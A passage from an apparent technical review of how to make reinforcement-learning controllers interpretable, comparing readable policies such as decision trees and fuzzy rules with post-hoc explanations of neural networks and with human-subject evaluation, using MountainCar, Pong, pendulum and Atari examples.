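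Measured checking times support the same conclusion. For Pong, a video game in which two paddles return a ball, Bastani and colleagues took five random states and computed how far each could change before the controller chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for a 769-node tree. For a neural network, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had no answer for the fifth after an hour. Kohler and colleagues used a solver to check, for 500 random queries per environment, whether a network would choose certain actions anywhere in a given region of states. Checking time rose steeply with network size. They credit Barceló and colleagues with showing that this time grows exponentially, but the 2020 paper proves the weaker results in the table.

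Random queries are a fair way to compare controllers, but an engineer has particular questions, such as whether the lander ever thrusts downwards near the ground. Being quick to check also doesn't make a controller easy to read. Software can analyse a 769-node tree in seconds, but nobody is likely to understand the tree by looking at it.

Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent and trained a 31-node decision tree that played it perfectly in tests. A solver then found a case in which the tree loses. If the ball starts close to one side, the paddle can jitter back and forth and fail to return it. The researchers examined the case by hand, located a region of states in which the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added one test at the top of the tree to correct it. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses, given a minimum vertical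 speed for the ball. This is probably the strongest evidence for the view that form matters, since a comparable repair to a network would mean retraining it without knowing whether that would fix the fault. However, the researchers found the fault with the solver, not by reading the tree. The original network did not fail in that case, though nobody could say whether it failed in others.

### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

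Counting operations doesn't distinguish clear code from confusing code of the same length. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, try to do so with a language model, in this case GPT-4. One copy of the model reads a program and explains it in ordinary language. A second copy sees only the explanation, along with a description of the programming language, and tries to write the program again. The score is the average similarity in behaviour between the originals and the rebuilt versions:

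score = (1/n) Σ B(π, rebuild(explain(π)))

Here n is the number of programs, π is each program in turn, and B runs from 0 (completely different behaviour) to 1 (identical).

If explanations could give the code line by line, even a neural network would score well, because its explanation could list the network's weights. The instructions therefore forbid line-by-line accounts and programming jargon, and a third copy of the model checks for jargon. The second copy gets five attempts at each program, and the best one counts.

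Bashir and colleagues tested the score on programs of known clarity, including deliberately obscured ones. For ten standard tasks in C, such as sorting a list, ordinary programs scored 1.0 and winners of a contest for unreadable code scored 0. They then added useless lines to 20 computer-generated policies for the strategy game MicroRTS.

| Computer-generated policies | Same action as the original | Same match result |
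|---|---|---|
| Unpadded | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| 10 useless lines added | 0.866 | 0.705 |
| 23 useless lines added | 0.732 | 0.490 |

Ten policies written by people showed the same decline. Most MicroRTS policies behave similarly much of the time, so the figures need a baseline. A different policy picked at random from the same collection chose the same action as the original in 73% of states and matched 62% of its results. Adding 23 useless lines to a program therefore made its explanation no more useful than a random pick. The language model did worst of all when it tried to write a good policy without any explanation, so the high scores for unpadded programs depend on the explanations.

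The test assumes that padding makes a program less interpretable to people, as it does to GPT-4. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the model may know more about strategy games than the intended reader. They advise against training programs to raise the score, because the explanations could turn into a code that only language models can use. They still regard user studies as the gold standard.

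In MountainCar, an explanation could score high even if it wasn't based on the numbers in the nine-number rule. Given the sentence "it rocks the car back and forth to build up speed", a language model could probably write "push in the direction of travel" from general knowledge, and that program agrees with the rule in most of the states the car visits. The score also depends on the language model, and a stronger one than GPT-4 might rebuild obscured programs that people still can't follow.

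### Whether readability costs performance

The controller "always push right" scores well on every measure described so far but never gets the car to the flag, so a measure of form is of little use without a measure of performance. The usual assumption is that engineers have to give up some performance to get a controller they can read.

Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She argues that when the inputs are meaningful, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, while interpreting the results and correcting the data led to much larger gains. Her examples are prediction problems with tables of meaningful variables. Some control problems are similar, such as MountainCar, where the three fuzzy rules came within a fraction of a step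 of the best possible average, but many are not.

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that the trade-off disappears for one family of control problems. An agent moves one step at a time through a grid with k box-shaped obstacles and must reach a goal by the shortest route. In two dimensions, the proof extends every edge of every obstacle into a full horizontal or vertical line and adds lines through the goal. These lines cut the plane into rectangles. From any point in a rectangle outside the obstacles, some shortest route goes to one of the rectangle's corners and then from corner to corner until it reaches the goal. A decision tree therefore only has to find the agent's rectangle, by repeatedly halving the list of lines, and then compare at most four corners. In d dimensions, the tree's depth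 grows no faster than log k + 2^d.

Depth measures the work needed to choose one action, so the theorem concerns only one of Lipton's two senses. With 100 obstacles, there can be 201 lines in each direction, which make 202 × 202, or about 40,800, rectangles. The tree needs roughly 16 tests to find the right rectangle and a few more to choose a corner. A person could follow those tests for any one position, but reading the whole policy could mean checking tens of thousands of cases. A smaller optimal tree might exist, since the proof gives only an upper limit.

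Experiments show that the trade-off between readability and performance varies from task to task. Bastani and colleagues measured how large a tree must be to reach a given score at Pong, where scores range from −21 to a perfect 21. They compared DAgger with their own method, VIPER.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

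The last point multiplies the size of the VIPER tree by six. An engineer who wanted to read the controller might well accept 20.

VIPER's trees are smaller because it concentrates on the states where a mistake is expensive. Let V(s) be the total reward the expert network expects from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the total if the controller first takes action a and then follows the expert. VIPER samples training states in proportion to

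V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over all actions, so the difference is the cost of the worst possible choice. When the ball is far away, any movement of the paddle will do and the tree can ignore the details. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the tree has to be right.

Kohler and colleagues compared forms of controller across many tasks and found that none was best overall. A small network gives the best trade-off between performance and interpretability on LunarLander, while a tree gives the best on Pong. None of their small policies solves the Atari game Seaquest. In some cases a simpler policy performed better than a more complex one. One likely reason networks do well on some tasks is that the right action depends on several variables combined. For example, the boundary between left and right in the MountainCar rule is a slanted line, 1.732x − 39.067v + 0.521 = 0, which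 an ordinary tree can only approximate with a staircase of separate tests on x and v.

The Seaquest result is weaker than it looks because it depends on imitation. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that when a tree can only approximate an expert badly, copying the expert produces a tree that performs poorly. A different strategy might suit a tree much better than the expert's. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that even VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible combination of size and performance. Failing to find a small policy by imitation therefore gives only an upper limit on how much performance a readable policy must give up. Mansour and colleagues make a similar point about Go and chess, where a good interpretable policy may exist that nobody has found.

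### Controllers written by a language model

One alternative to copying a network is to search for readable programs directly. Bosio and Mueller gave an open language model with 15 billion parameters a description of the task and two programs to improve on. They put the programs that scored best in simulation into later prompts. A run produced around 10,000 programs and took roughly ten hours on one graphics card. The only opaque component is the language model, which is used to design the controller but not to run it. The researchers had to find a suitable reward by trial and error, and the search also often produced programs that kept the pendulum spinning.

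Their pendulum program is short enough to check by hand. Let θ be the angle from upright. Near the top, the equation of motion they print is approximately

θ″ = 19.6θ − 0.4θ′ + u

where θ′ is the angular speed, θ″ is the angular acceleration and u is the controller's push. Gravity contributes the 19.6θ, which drives the pendulum away from upright. They also restate the program as a formula, in which u = 5θ − 0.9θ′ near the top. Taken literally, the 5θ adds to gravity instead of opposing it, and the pendulum falls. The program itself probably works because it reverses the sign of one measurement before computing the angle, a detail that the formula leaves out. A reader who knows the physics can find this slip in a minute, which is a good argument for short controllers. It also shows how easily people can read a two-line formula, find it plausible and miss that it has the wrong sign.

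In Bosio and Mueller's second, harder task, the controller moves a cup in a vertical plane to catch a ball attached to it by a 30-centimetre string. The best program has ten conditions on the positions and speeds of the cup and ball. Three of them test whether a position exceeds 0.8, which can never happen because the cup can't move more than 0.25 from the centre and the string is too short for the ball to get that far. They removed these conditions by hand. The conditions resemble the rules that never apply in Shahnazari and colleagues' MountainCar policy. In both cases, a reader needs to know the limits of the system to see that part of the text does nothing. The program also uses the cup's height to set its horizontal target, which looks like a mistake, but it catches the ball most of the time.

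Bosio and Mueller then noticed that the ball often hit the side of the cup, so they added two lines to the program to lower the cup slightly when the ball is well above it. Over 10,000 simulated attempts, the number of failures to catch the ball within 15 seconds fell significantly. This is good evidence that a readable form makes a controller easier to change. But they found the problem by watching the system move, and reading the code would probably not have revealed it. They also had to run the simulation again to learn whether the change helped.

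### Short rules over meaningless inputs

A serious objection to measures of form is that they ignore what the symbols stand for. Suppose an engineer replaces position and velocity in the MountainCar rule with two new inputs, p = x + 10v and q = x − 10v. The score for pushing left was

0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

and becomes

−1.057p + 2.026q + 0.575

With the other two scores rewritten in the same way, the controller chooses the same actions as before and still uses nine numbers and six multiplications. But p and q don't correspond to anything a person would recognise in the valley, and the pattern in which leftward motion favours a left push is no longer visible.

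Inputs like these fail Lipton's test of decomposability. He adds that simple models often need elaborate inputs to compete with complex ones. In one of his own comparisons, linear models could approach the performance of recurrent neural networks only with heavily engineered features, so the complexity had moved from the model into its inputs. A model's weights can mislead even when its inputs are meaningful. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age, because old people are both more likely to be vaccinated and more vulnerable to flu.

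The Pong tree has a version of this problem because it reads seven numbers, including the ball's position and velocity, while the game supplies only images. Other software has to turn the images into numbers, and if it loses track of the ball, the paddle will miss even if every test in the tree is correct. Bastani and colleagues consider the restriction to such inputs reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most formal verification needs a model of the system in those terms anyway. That seems fair for a robot with position sensors, but for one that steers by camera, the software that processes the images may be harder to interpret than the tree.

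Supporters of readable controllers can accept this. Rudin says that interpretability depends on the domain and that simple models match complex ones mainly where the inputs are meaningful, and Glanois and colleagues ask for intelligible inputs as well as an intelligible rule. But measures such as operation counts, bytes and checking times come out the same whether the inputs are x and v or p and q, so someone who knows the system still has to judge whether the inputs mean anything to the people who will read the controller.

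## The view that an opaque controller can be explained from outside

None of the small policies that Kohler and colleagues trained could solve Seaquest, and the best controller for a hard task may well be a large network. Many researchers would still use that network as the controller and produce a separate account of what it does. Most of their methods need only the controller's inputs and outputs, so they also work when the supplier won't reveal the controller's code. The account has to be simple enough to read and accurate enough to be useful, and researchers disagree about how to measure its accuracy.

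### Four kinds of account

A *heat map* marks the inputs that most influenced an action. For a video game it colours parts of the screen, and for a controller with named inputs it is a list of numbers. One way to make it is to alter an input, for instance by blurring a patch of the screen, and record how much the output changes. SHAP, a popular alternative, uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and for each input averages the change in the output when that input is revealed.

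For the MountainCar controller at x = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the score for pushing left minus the score for pushing right is −1.13, so the controller pushes the car right. SHAP explains this difference by replacing stand-in values with the actual inputs and measuring how the difference changes. If the stand-in is the middle of the permitted range (x = −0.3, v = 0), using the actual position changes the difference by 1.732 × (−0.2), or −0.35, and using the actual velocity changes it by −39.067 × 0.02, or −0.78. SHAP therefore attributes about 70% of the change to velocity. If the stand-in is the bottom of the valley, it attributes almost none to position. The controller and the state are the same in both cases, so the explanations differ only because the analyst chose a different stand-in.

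A *surrogate policy* is a simpler controller, such as a decision tree, trained to imitate the original. The original network stays in control and people only read the tree, whereas Bastani and colleagues used their trees as controllers.

*Reward decomposition* splits the total reward that the controller expects into parts. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, a benchmark for explanation methods, class it among the methods that explain a controller through its reward. Suppose a lander's reward has one part for fuel and one for touching down gently. The learner keeps an estimate of each, and they add up to the total:

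Q(s, a) = Q_fuel(s, a) + Q_landing(s, a)

If firing the engine loses 3 points for fuel but adds 10 points of expected landing reward, that comparison explains why the controller fires it. The comparison uses the learner's estimates, which may be wrong, and developers usually have to plan for this kind of explanation before training. MountainCar's reward has only one part, so it can't be split for such a comparison.

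Finally, an explanation from outside can describe the controller in terms that control engineers already know, such as how quickly a disturbance dies away or how the controller balances error against control effort.

### Fidelity, worked out for MountainCar

The usual measure of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the original. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, write it as

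F = (1/|S|) Σ 1{surrogate(s) = original(s)}

where S is a set of states and the bracket counts 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise.

The rule "it pushes the way the car is moving" can serve as a surrogate for the MountainCar controller. Straight lines separate the controller's three actions, so the agreement between the rule and the controller can be calculated geometrically over the full range of positions (−1.2 to 0.6) and velocities (−0.07 to 0.07). The two match on about 76% of that area. The controller pushes against the motion on another 14% and coasts on the remaining 10%. At x = 0 and v = 0.01, for example, it scores left at 0.27, coasting at −0.40 and right at 0.14, so it pushes left while the car moves right.

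Many of those states never arise in practice. Under the nine-number rule, a car that starts at rest at x = −0.5 takes 114 steps to reach the flag. The surrogate matches the controller in 99 (88%) of the 113 states in which the car is moving. Eight of the mismatches occur as the car slows near the top of the left-hand slope, where the controller starts pushing right early. Five occur just short of the flag, where the controller coasts or pushes left and momentum carries the car the rest of the way. A fidelity score therefore means little without a description of the states used to calculate it.

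Researchers also value *sparsity*, meaning that an explanation mentions few inputs or rules, but it often conflicts with fidelity. The surrogate above uses only velocity. A rule that also uses position, "push left if v is below 0.044x + 0.013, otherwise push right", matches the controller on about 90% of the range, but it needs a second input and two awkward numbers.

### Why matching actions can produce different motion

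A faulty copy of the MountainCar controller might follow the original exactly, except that it always pushes right when the position is between −0.65 and −0.10 and the speed is no more than 0.02 in either direction. This fault changes the action on less than 4% of the range of positions and speeds.

| Surrogate | Match over the full range | Match on the controller's own run | Gets to the flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
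| Push the way the car is moving | 76% | 88% | yes |
| Copy with the fault | 96% | 93% | never |

The faulty copy leaves the car rocking near the bottom of the valley from every permitted start, because it never makes the left push that begins the climb. Yet it does better than the working rule on both fidelity scores. The fault shows up only if the copy drives the car. On its own run from x = −0.5, the copy matches the controller in a little over 60% of states, because the car never leaves the region where the copy is wrong.

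Researchers in imitation learning make the same argument with a worst case. Suppose a copy errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers, so its first error spoils all the remaining steps. In a run of T steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly εT²/2, compared with εT in one-off prediction. With 99.9% fidelity and 200 steps, that is about 20 spoiled steps instead of 0.2. Errors often do less damage in real systems, but an engineer can't tell from fidelity alone whether that is true of a particular system.

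Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) report a LunarLander case in *ReShap* where the more faithful surrogate performed worse. A decision tree matched one of their networks in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return (total reward). A logistic regression, which scores each action much as the MountainCar rule does, matched the network in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of its return. They conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for a surrogate that will replace the network. But a surrogate that earns about twice the network's return is also an inaccurate description of it, and a better test of a description would be how closely the surrogate's runs resemble the network's.

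They also tried a linear regression that predicts the action's number and rounds it. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so a state halfway between "left" and "right" comes out as "main". Errors accumulated over each episode until the lander crashed, and returns fell as low as −1,471% of the network's.

High fidelity can also be trivial. One of their networks for the maze game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action in every recorded state, so every surrogate matched it. In the Flappy Bird data that Xiong and colleagues collected, the agent was idle about ten times as often as it flapped. A surrogate that never flaps would score roughly 91%, but the bird would fall to the ground. Researchers should therefore also report the score of a surrogate that always takes the most common action.

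### SILVER and the surrogates it produces

SILVER, a method that Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, combines SHAP with surrogates. It worked on small problems with two actions. Qian and Zhao extended it to Atari games, where a network first condenses the screen into 16 numbers. Their version has five steps:

1. Compute the SHAP values of the 16 numbers for each recorded state.
2. Group the states by their SHAP values into as many clusters as there are actions.
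3. For each pair of clusters, find the state closest to the boundary between them.
4. Ask the original network which action it takes in that state.
5. Train a tree or a regression on these boundary states.

The surrogate learns from one example per pair of actions, which gives 36 examples for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 in RoadRunner, a chase game. So few states are unlikely to represent a whole game, and the results are erratic. One logistic regression matched its Ms. Pac-Man network in 82.9% of states but played badly. A tree for RoadRunner matched its network in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the network did. *ReShap*, a follow-up with the same first author, drops the boundary states and trains on everything the network did in 1,000 episodes. Its trees came very close to the scores of two of the three Ms. Pac-Man networks, and the third was the network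 with only one action.

Qian and Zhao also ran a study with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. Participants saw states from Ms. Pac-Man together with the surrogate tree, worked out the tree's action in four trials, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time. Because the tree's inputs have no known meaning, participants only had to check conditions such as whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, which anyone can do without knowing the game. They also predicted the tree's action rather than the network's, so even a participant who answered every trial correctly would have no way to notice where the two differ.

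### Fuzzy rules for a pendulum and a robot

Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, address the closed-loop problem directly. Their surrogate is a set of fuzzy if-then rules. One version covers the full range of states, and a local version covers the behaviour that follows from one starting state. They train the local version in three steps:

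1. Fit the rules to the controller's actions near the starting state.
2. Continue training on a mixture of nearby states and states from the full range, because the system may leave the neighbourhood.
3. Simulate the system once with the controller and once with the rules, then adjust the rules to reduce the difference between the two runs.

They tested this on a pendulum balanced on a cart. The table gives average errors over 50 starting states, first in the force the rules choose and then in the pendulum's angle during the run.

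| Surrogate | Error in force | Error in angle |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 102.64 | 0.0228 |
| Local, after step 1 | 5.00 | 0.0247 |
| Local, after step 2 | 8.22 | 0.0034 |
| Local, after step 3 | 2.54 | 0.0012 |

Step 1 makes the force about 20 times more accurate but the angle slightly worse, while step 2 makes the angle seven times better and the force less accurate. This is the clearest evidence in the literature covered here that accuracy at individual states and accuracy over a run are different properties. The pendulum was a favourable test in one respect, because its controller was also fuzzy and the rules had a similar form. Step 3 also requires a simulator or equations of motion, which an outsider may not have.

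The nine resulting rules are easy to follow. For instance, if the pendulum is leaning and turning in the negative direction, the force is about −21,317. The direction of turning mostly determines the direction of the force, and the angle adjusts its size.

The second test used a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles. Its controller is a neural network with 14 inputs, mostly coordinates. Yin and colleagues translated these into five quantities that mean more to a person: the distance and angle to the target, the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle, and the robot's speed. They explain the absolute difference between the two wheel commands, which measures how sharply the robot turns. Because this difference omits direction, the explanation can't distinguish a left turn from a right turn.

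The paper compares its fuzzy rules with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a linear formula around one state. It defines *faithfulness* as the correlation between the importance an explanation gives each input and that input's approximate effect on the output. Over four obstacle layouts, the rules averaged 0.61 to 0.67, SHAP 0.54 to 0.59 and LIME 0.45 to 0.52. The rules also accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation in turning, compared with 24% to 29% for LIME. The rules' advantage over LIME is large, but their advantage over SHAP is small on one of the layouts (0.609 against 0.590, with a spread of about 0.15 in each). None of these measures tests the rules by having them control the robot, which is odd given the pendulum results. The engineer who uses the explanations is also simulated.

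### Recovering what a controller seems to optimise

A different approach, inverse optimal control, explains a controller by the goal it appears to pursue. It starts from a classical design method, the linear quadratic regulator. For a pendulum with angle θ, angular speed ω and push u, the engineer chooses a cost for each step:

cost = q₁θ² + 2q₁₂θω + q₂ω² + ru²

A large q₁ penalises leaning, and a large r penalises effort. Given a linear model of the system, standard mathematics gives the controller with the lowest total penalty.

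Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, work backwards from a controller's behaviour to the weights. They record the closed loop near the behaviour they want to explain, fit a linear model to the recordings, and search for the weights whose optimal controller would most closely reproduce the recorded motion. Doubling every weight would leave the optimal controller unchanged, so only the ratios matter, and for the pendulum they set the weight r to 1.

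They tested the method on model predictive controllers, which repeatedly plan a fixed number of steps ahead and carry out the first. These are not learned controllers, but their weights are known, so the researchers could check the answers. In a simple two-variable system with true weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the method recovered 0.265 and 0.112 when the controller planned ten steps ahead. With five steps, it recovered 0.014 and 0.041, which are much smaller, and the second weight is now larger than the first. The five-step result is arguably more useful, because the recovered weights reproduced the controller's motion better than the true weights did. A controller that plans only five steps ahead corrects errors less aggressively, so an engineer who read only the true weights would have expected the wrong behaviour.

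The pendulum shows how much care the answers need. Its controller had weights of 1,000 on angle and 100 on speed. Near the upright position, the method recovered

11.7θ² + 36.4θω + 28.3ω²

which is almost exactly (3.42θ + 5.32ω)². This is zero when ω = −0.64θ, so the controller behaves as if it aimed to bring the pendulum back at a speed proportional to its lean. That is a helpful description, and nobody could have read it off the original settings. But when Porcari and colleagues ruled out the mixed term θω, they recovered 63.9 for angle and 49.0 for speed. Angle now outweighs speed, while in the full formula speed outweighs angle. Two engineers with the same recordings could reach opposite conclusions about which one the controller prioritises. The full formula fits the motion better, which is a reason to prefer it, but an engineer might well choose the simpler one because it is easier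 to read.

A more basic objection is that some cost function of this kind exists for a very wide range of controllers that stabilise a linear system, so finding one doesn't show that anybody designed or trained the controller to minimise it. The weights are a compact summary of local behaviour and change from place to place, for example when the pendulum is held horizontal. The method is of little use for MountainCar, where the car never settles at a resting point.

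### Altering the inputs

Researchers measure a heat map's fidelity by altering the controller's inputs, because a heat map doesn't choose actions that they could compare with the controller's. If the heat map is right, changing the inputs it marks as important should change the controller's output a lot, and changing the others should have little effect. Xiong and colleagues replaced inputs with zero and counted how often the action stayed the same. They also added a little random noise to inputs and measured how far the output moved. The table shows CartPole results for three of the seven explanation methods they compared. TabularSHAP is their own method, and integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each input along a path from a neutral starting point.

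| Method | Same action, important inputs zeroed (low is good) | Same action, other inputs zeroed (high is good) | Change from noise, important inputs (high is good) | Change from noise, other inputs (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP does best when inputs are set to zero. Under noise, its ranking looks backwards, because disturbing the inputs it ranks as unimportant has the larger effect. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the noise tests, which they say lack a solid theoretical basis. Another possible reason is that TabularSHAP explains a set of decision trees trained to copy the network, and those trees may respond to noise differently than the network does.

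The zeroing tests have a weakness in control problems, where setting inputs to zero gives the controller false information rather than removing it. Zero is a sensible stand-in for a missing word in a sentence, but in CartPole four zeros describe a pole that is upright and still. In MountainCar, a velocity of zero means that the car has stopped.

The benchmark also measures *stability*, or how much an explanation changes when the input barely does. The score is the largest value of

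(relative change in the explanation) / (relative change in the input)

over small changes to the input, so lower is better. On CartPole it ranged from 13.7 for integrated gradients to 54.7 for a method that blurs inputs. Stability is desirable but easy to achieve with a useless explanation, since "it was the velocity" is perfectly stable if one gives it every time. A controller may also switch abruptly from left to right, and an accurate explanation should change there too.

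Other researchers scramble the network's weights. If the heat map still looks much the same, it can't have depended on what the network learned.

In games, researchers can change the situation itself, as Atrey, Clary and Jensen did in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), an early and influential critique of heat maps. In the game Amidar, they altered the displayed score. The agent's play got worse by different amounts depending on the alteration, but the heat maps stayed similar. In Breakout, heat around a tunnel through the bricks had suggested that agents learn to aim for tunnels, but the heat did not reliably follow the tunnel when the researchers moved it. They recommend treating heat maps as a source of hypotheses to test by experiment. Only studies with people can show whether the maps help them identify an agent's goal.

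### Whether an imperfect account is good enough

Rudin's objection that an imperfect explanation must be wrong somewhere applies to all of these accounts. For example, the account "It pushes the way the car is moving" is wrong on about a quarter of the MountainCar range.

One reply is that software can detect many of these errors as they happen. Because the original controller is still running, a monitor can compare its action with the surrogate's at every step and withhold the explanation when they differ. This is an advantage over explaining a system that nobody can query. However, the monitor compares only actions. If the controller pushes right because of the velocity and the surrogate pushes right because of the position, the monitor will not detect the error.

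A second reply is that some uses don't need much accuracy. Xiong and colleagues, at the games company NetEase, describe a fault in bots for a fighting game. The bots should have followed a basic attack with a special skill, but they made the basic attack twice before using the skill. For the moment of the mistake, TabularSHAP's top-ranked input was a flag indicating that the skill was unavailable. Engineers traced the flag to a bug in code that failed to register that the bot was still on the ground after an attack. After they fixed it, the bots learned the combination. An engineer could have found the flag by looking through the inputs, but there can be hundreds of them (the company's basketball game has 520), and the ranking showed where to start.

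The engineers used the explanation only to decide where to look, and they confirmed it by finding the bug. If it had been wrong, they would have lost some time. Rudin's objection is much stronger when someone uses an explanation to argue that a controller has no faults, because then nothing else would catch an error in the explanation.

### Explanations in words

Language models can turn any of these accounts into prose, which makes them easier to read but can introduce errors. Yin and colleagues gave the pendulum rules to GPT-5.2, which described the controller as a "damping-dominated stabilizer" that opposes the pendulum's motion. The description is good, but the rules only pair a negative turning speed with a negative force on the cart. The model had to add the fact that pushing the cart the way the pendulum is falling brings the cart back under it. It might add the same physics when describing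 a bad controller.

Qian and colleagues had a language model explain their Ms. Pac-Man decision tree. According to the explanation, the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This is faithful to the tree, but a reader can't learn anything from it about ghosts or pellets.

Some recent robot and driving models output a reason before they act. The reason can be plausible and still have little to do with the action, so it isn't direct evidence of why the model acts. A basic check is whether the two are consistent, for example whether a car actually slows when it outputs that it is slowing for a pedestrian. A stricter check is to replace the reason with "the road is clear" and see whether the action changes. If it doesn't, the text is at best what Rosenfeld and Richardson call a justification.

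### Measures that look inside the network

All the methods so far treat the network as a black box, or nearly so. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) test whether individual neurons in small networks have distinct roles. Because the possible roles aren't known in advance, they train a decision tree to predict each neuron's output from the state of the system, and treat every path through the tree as a behaviour, such as "leaning right and turning clockwise".

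They then compute three scores. *Variance* measures how much a neuron's output varies within one behaviour. *Modularity* is high if each neuron carries information about one behaviour and little about the rest. The *mutual information gap* approaches the question from the side of the behaviour. For each behaviour k, it is roughly

(I_best − I_second) / H_k

where I_best is the information that the most informative neuron carries about the behaviour, I_second is the same for the runner-up, and H_k is the uncertainty about whether the behaviour is occurring. The full formula also corrects for behaviours that overlap. A large gap means that one neuron clearly represents the behaviour.

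Wang and colleagues compared six network designs on a pendulum, a simulated running robot and a simulated car that steers from camera images. One design, the neural circuit policy, generally did best. Its gap was 0.39 on the driving task, where no other design exceeded 0.20. In the running robot's neural circuit policy, one neuron follows the phases of the stride and another peaks when the robot is about to trip. An engineer could monitor the second neuron as a warning signal.

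The evidence that these scores measure interpretability is weaker. The researchers compared them with the number and length of the tree paths, because an earlier study had found that people respond more slowly to longer explanations. The gap correlated moderately with these sizes on the pendulum (0.43 to 0.51) and more strongly on driving (0.66 to 0.77), though the driving figures compare only six networks. Variance had almost no correlation with them on the pendulum. The check is also not independent of the scores, because the paths come from the same trees that define the behaviours, and no participants tried to understand the networks. The scores also don't measure whether the behaviours are good, so a network with one neuron devoted to steering off the road could score very well.

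## The view that only tests on people show whether a controller is understood

Researchers can compute file sizes, fidelity scores and Wang and colleagues' measures of single neurons without anyone trying to understand the controller, so some think these numbers are poor evidence of understanding. ISO/IEC defines explainability by whether an audience comprehends the reasons for a system's behaviour, and Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability by what a human can understand. Both definitions describe an effect on a person, so calling a controller interpretable is a prediction that people can understand it, which remains untested until some of them have tried. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal, which the sender can't assume anyone has understood without checking.

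Glanois and colleagues could reject the definition because they treat interpretability as a quality of the model itself. But the main reason to want an interpretable model is that it should help people, and only tests on people can show whether it does.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy, such as the depth of a tree.
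- *Human-grounded* evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified version of the real task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- *Application-grounded* evaluation gives the intended users the real task, or part of it. Operators of a cooling plant might use an explanation to look for faults in its controller.

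Testing people on the real task gives the best evidence, because it tests what the explanation is for, but experts are expensive and hard to recruit. Simplified tasks allow more participants and more control, such as over how much time people have. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies in place of tests on people mainly for types of model that have already been tested with people. They also accept them for immature methods and where an experiment on people would be unethical. In tests on real tasks, they want researchers to compare the machine's explanation with one written by a person.

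### How often researchers test people

Suh and colleagues searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on people.

That figure is almost certainly too low, because the search missed any paper that tested people but described the test in other words. Surveys based on reading the papers find higher shares, though still minorities. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers, a fifth of which had evaluated their methods with users, and another of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, eight of which had done so.

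Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not state how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students to judge tools meant for pilots or doctors. Some only asked participants whether the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 607 papers that included user studies and found that most lacked a baseline or a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no information about the system. Without a placebo group, a researcher can't tell whether participants responded to an explanation's content or only to its presence.

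### Objective tests of understanding

Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation, which they call its *actionability*. They describe several tests for people who are debugging a controller or working alongside one.

| Test | What it can show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Whether people can follow one decision | Sometimes easy to guess; reveals little about a long run |
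| Pick the goal from a list | Whether people know what the controller's training rewarded | Needs several controllers trained on different rewards |
| Pick the next sub-goal | Whether people can follow the next stretch of behaviour | No agreed way to establish the right answer |
| Find a change of state that changes the action | Whether people know what a decision depends on | The smallest such change can be expensive to compute |
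| Time taken | How much effort the explanation demands | Very noisy |
| Score of a human-machine team | Whether the team does its job well | A team can do well without any explanation |
| Conflicts within the team | Whether people and machines coordinate | Hard to measure |

MountainCar shows why the choice of test matters. Suppose participants learn that the controller "pushes the way the car is moving". Someone who applied this explanation perfectly would be right in only about 76% of the full range of states, so a low score could mean either that people misunderstood the explanation or that it was inaccurate. Participants with the nine numbers and a calculator could score 100% on the same test without realising that the car needs a run-up.

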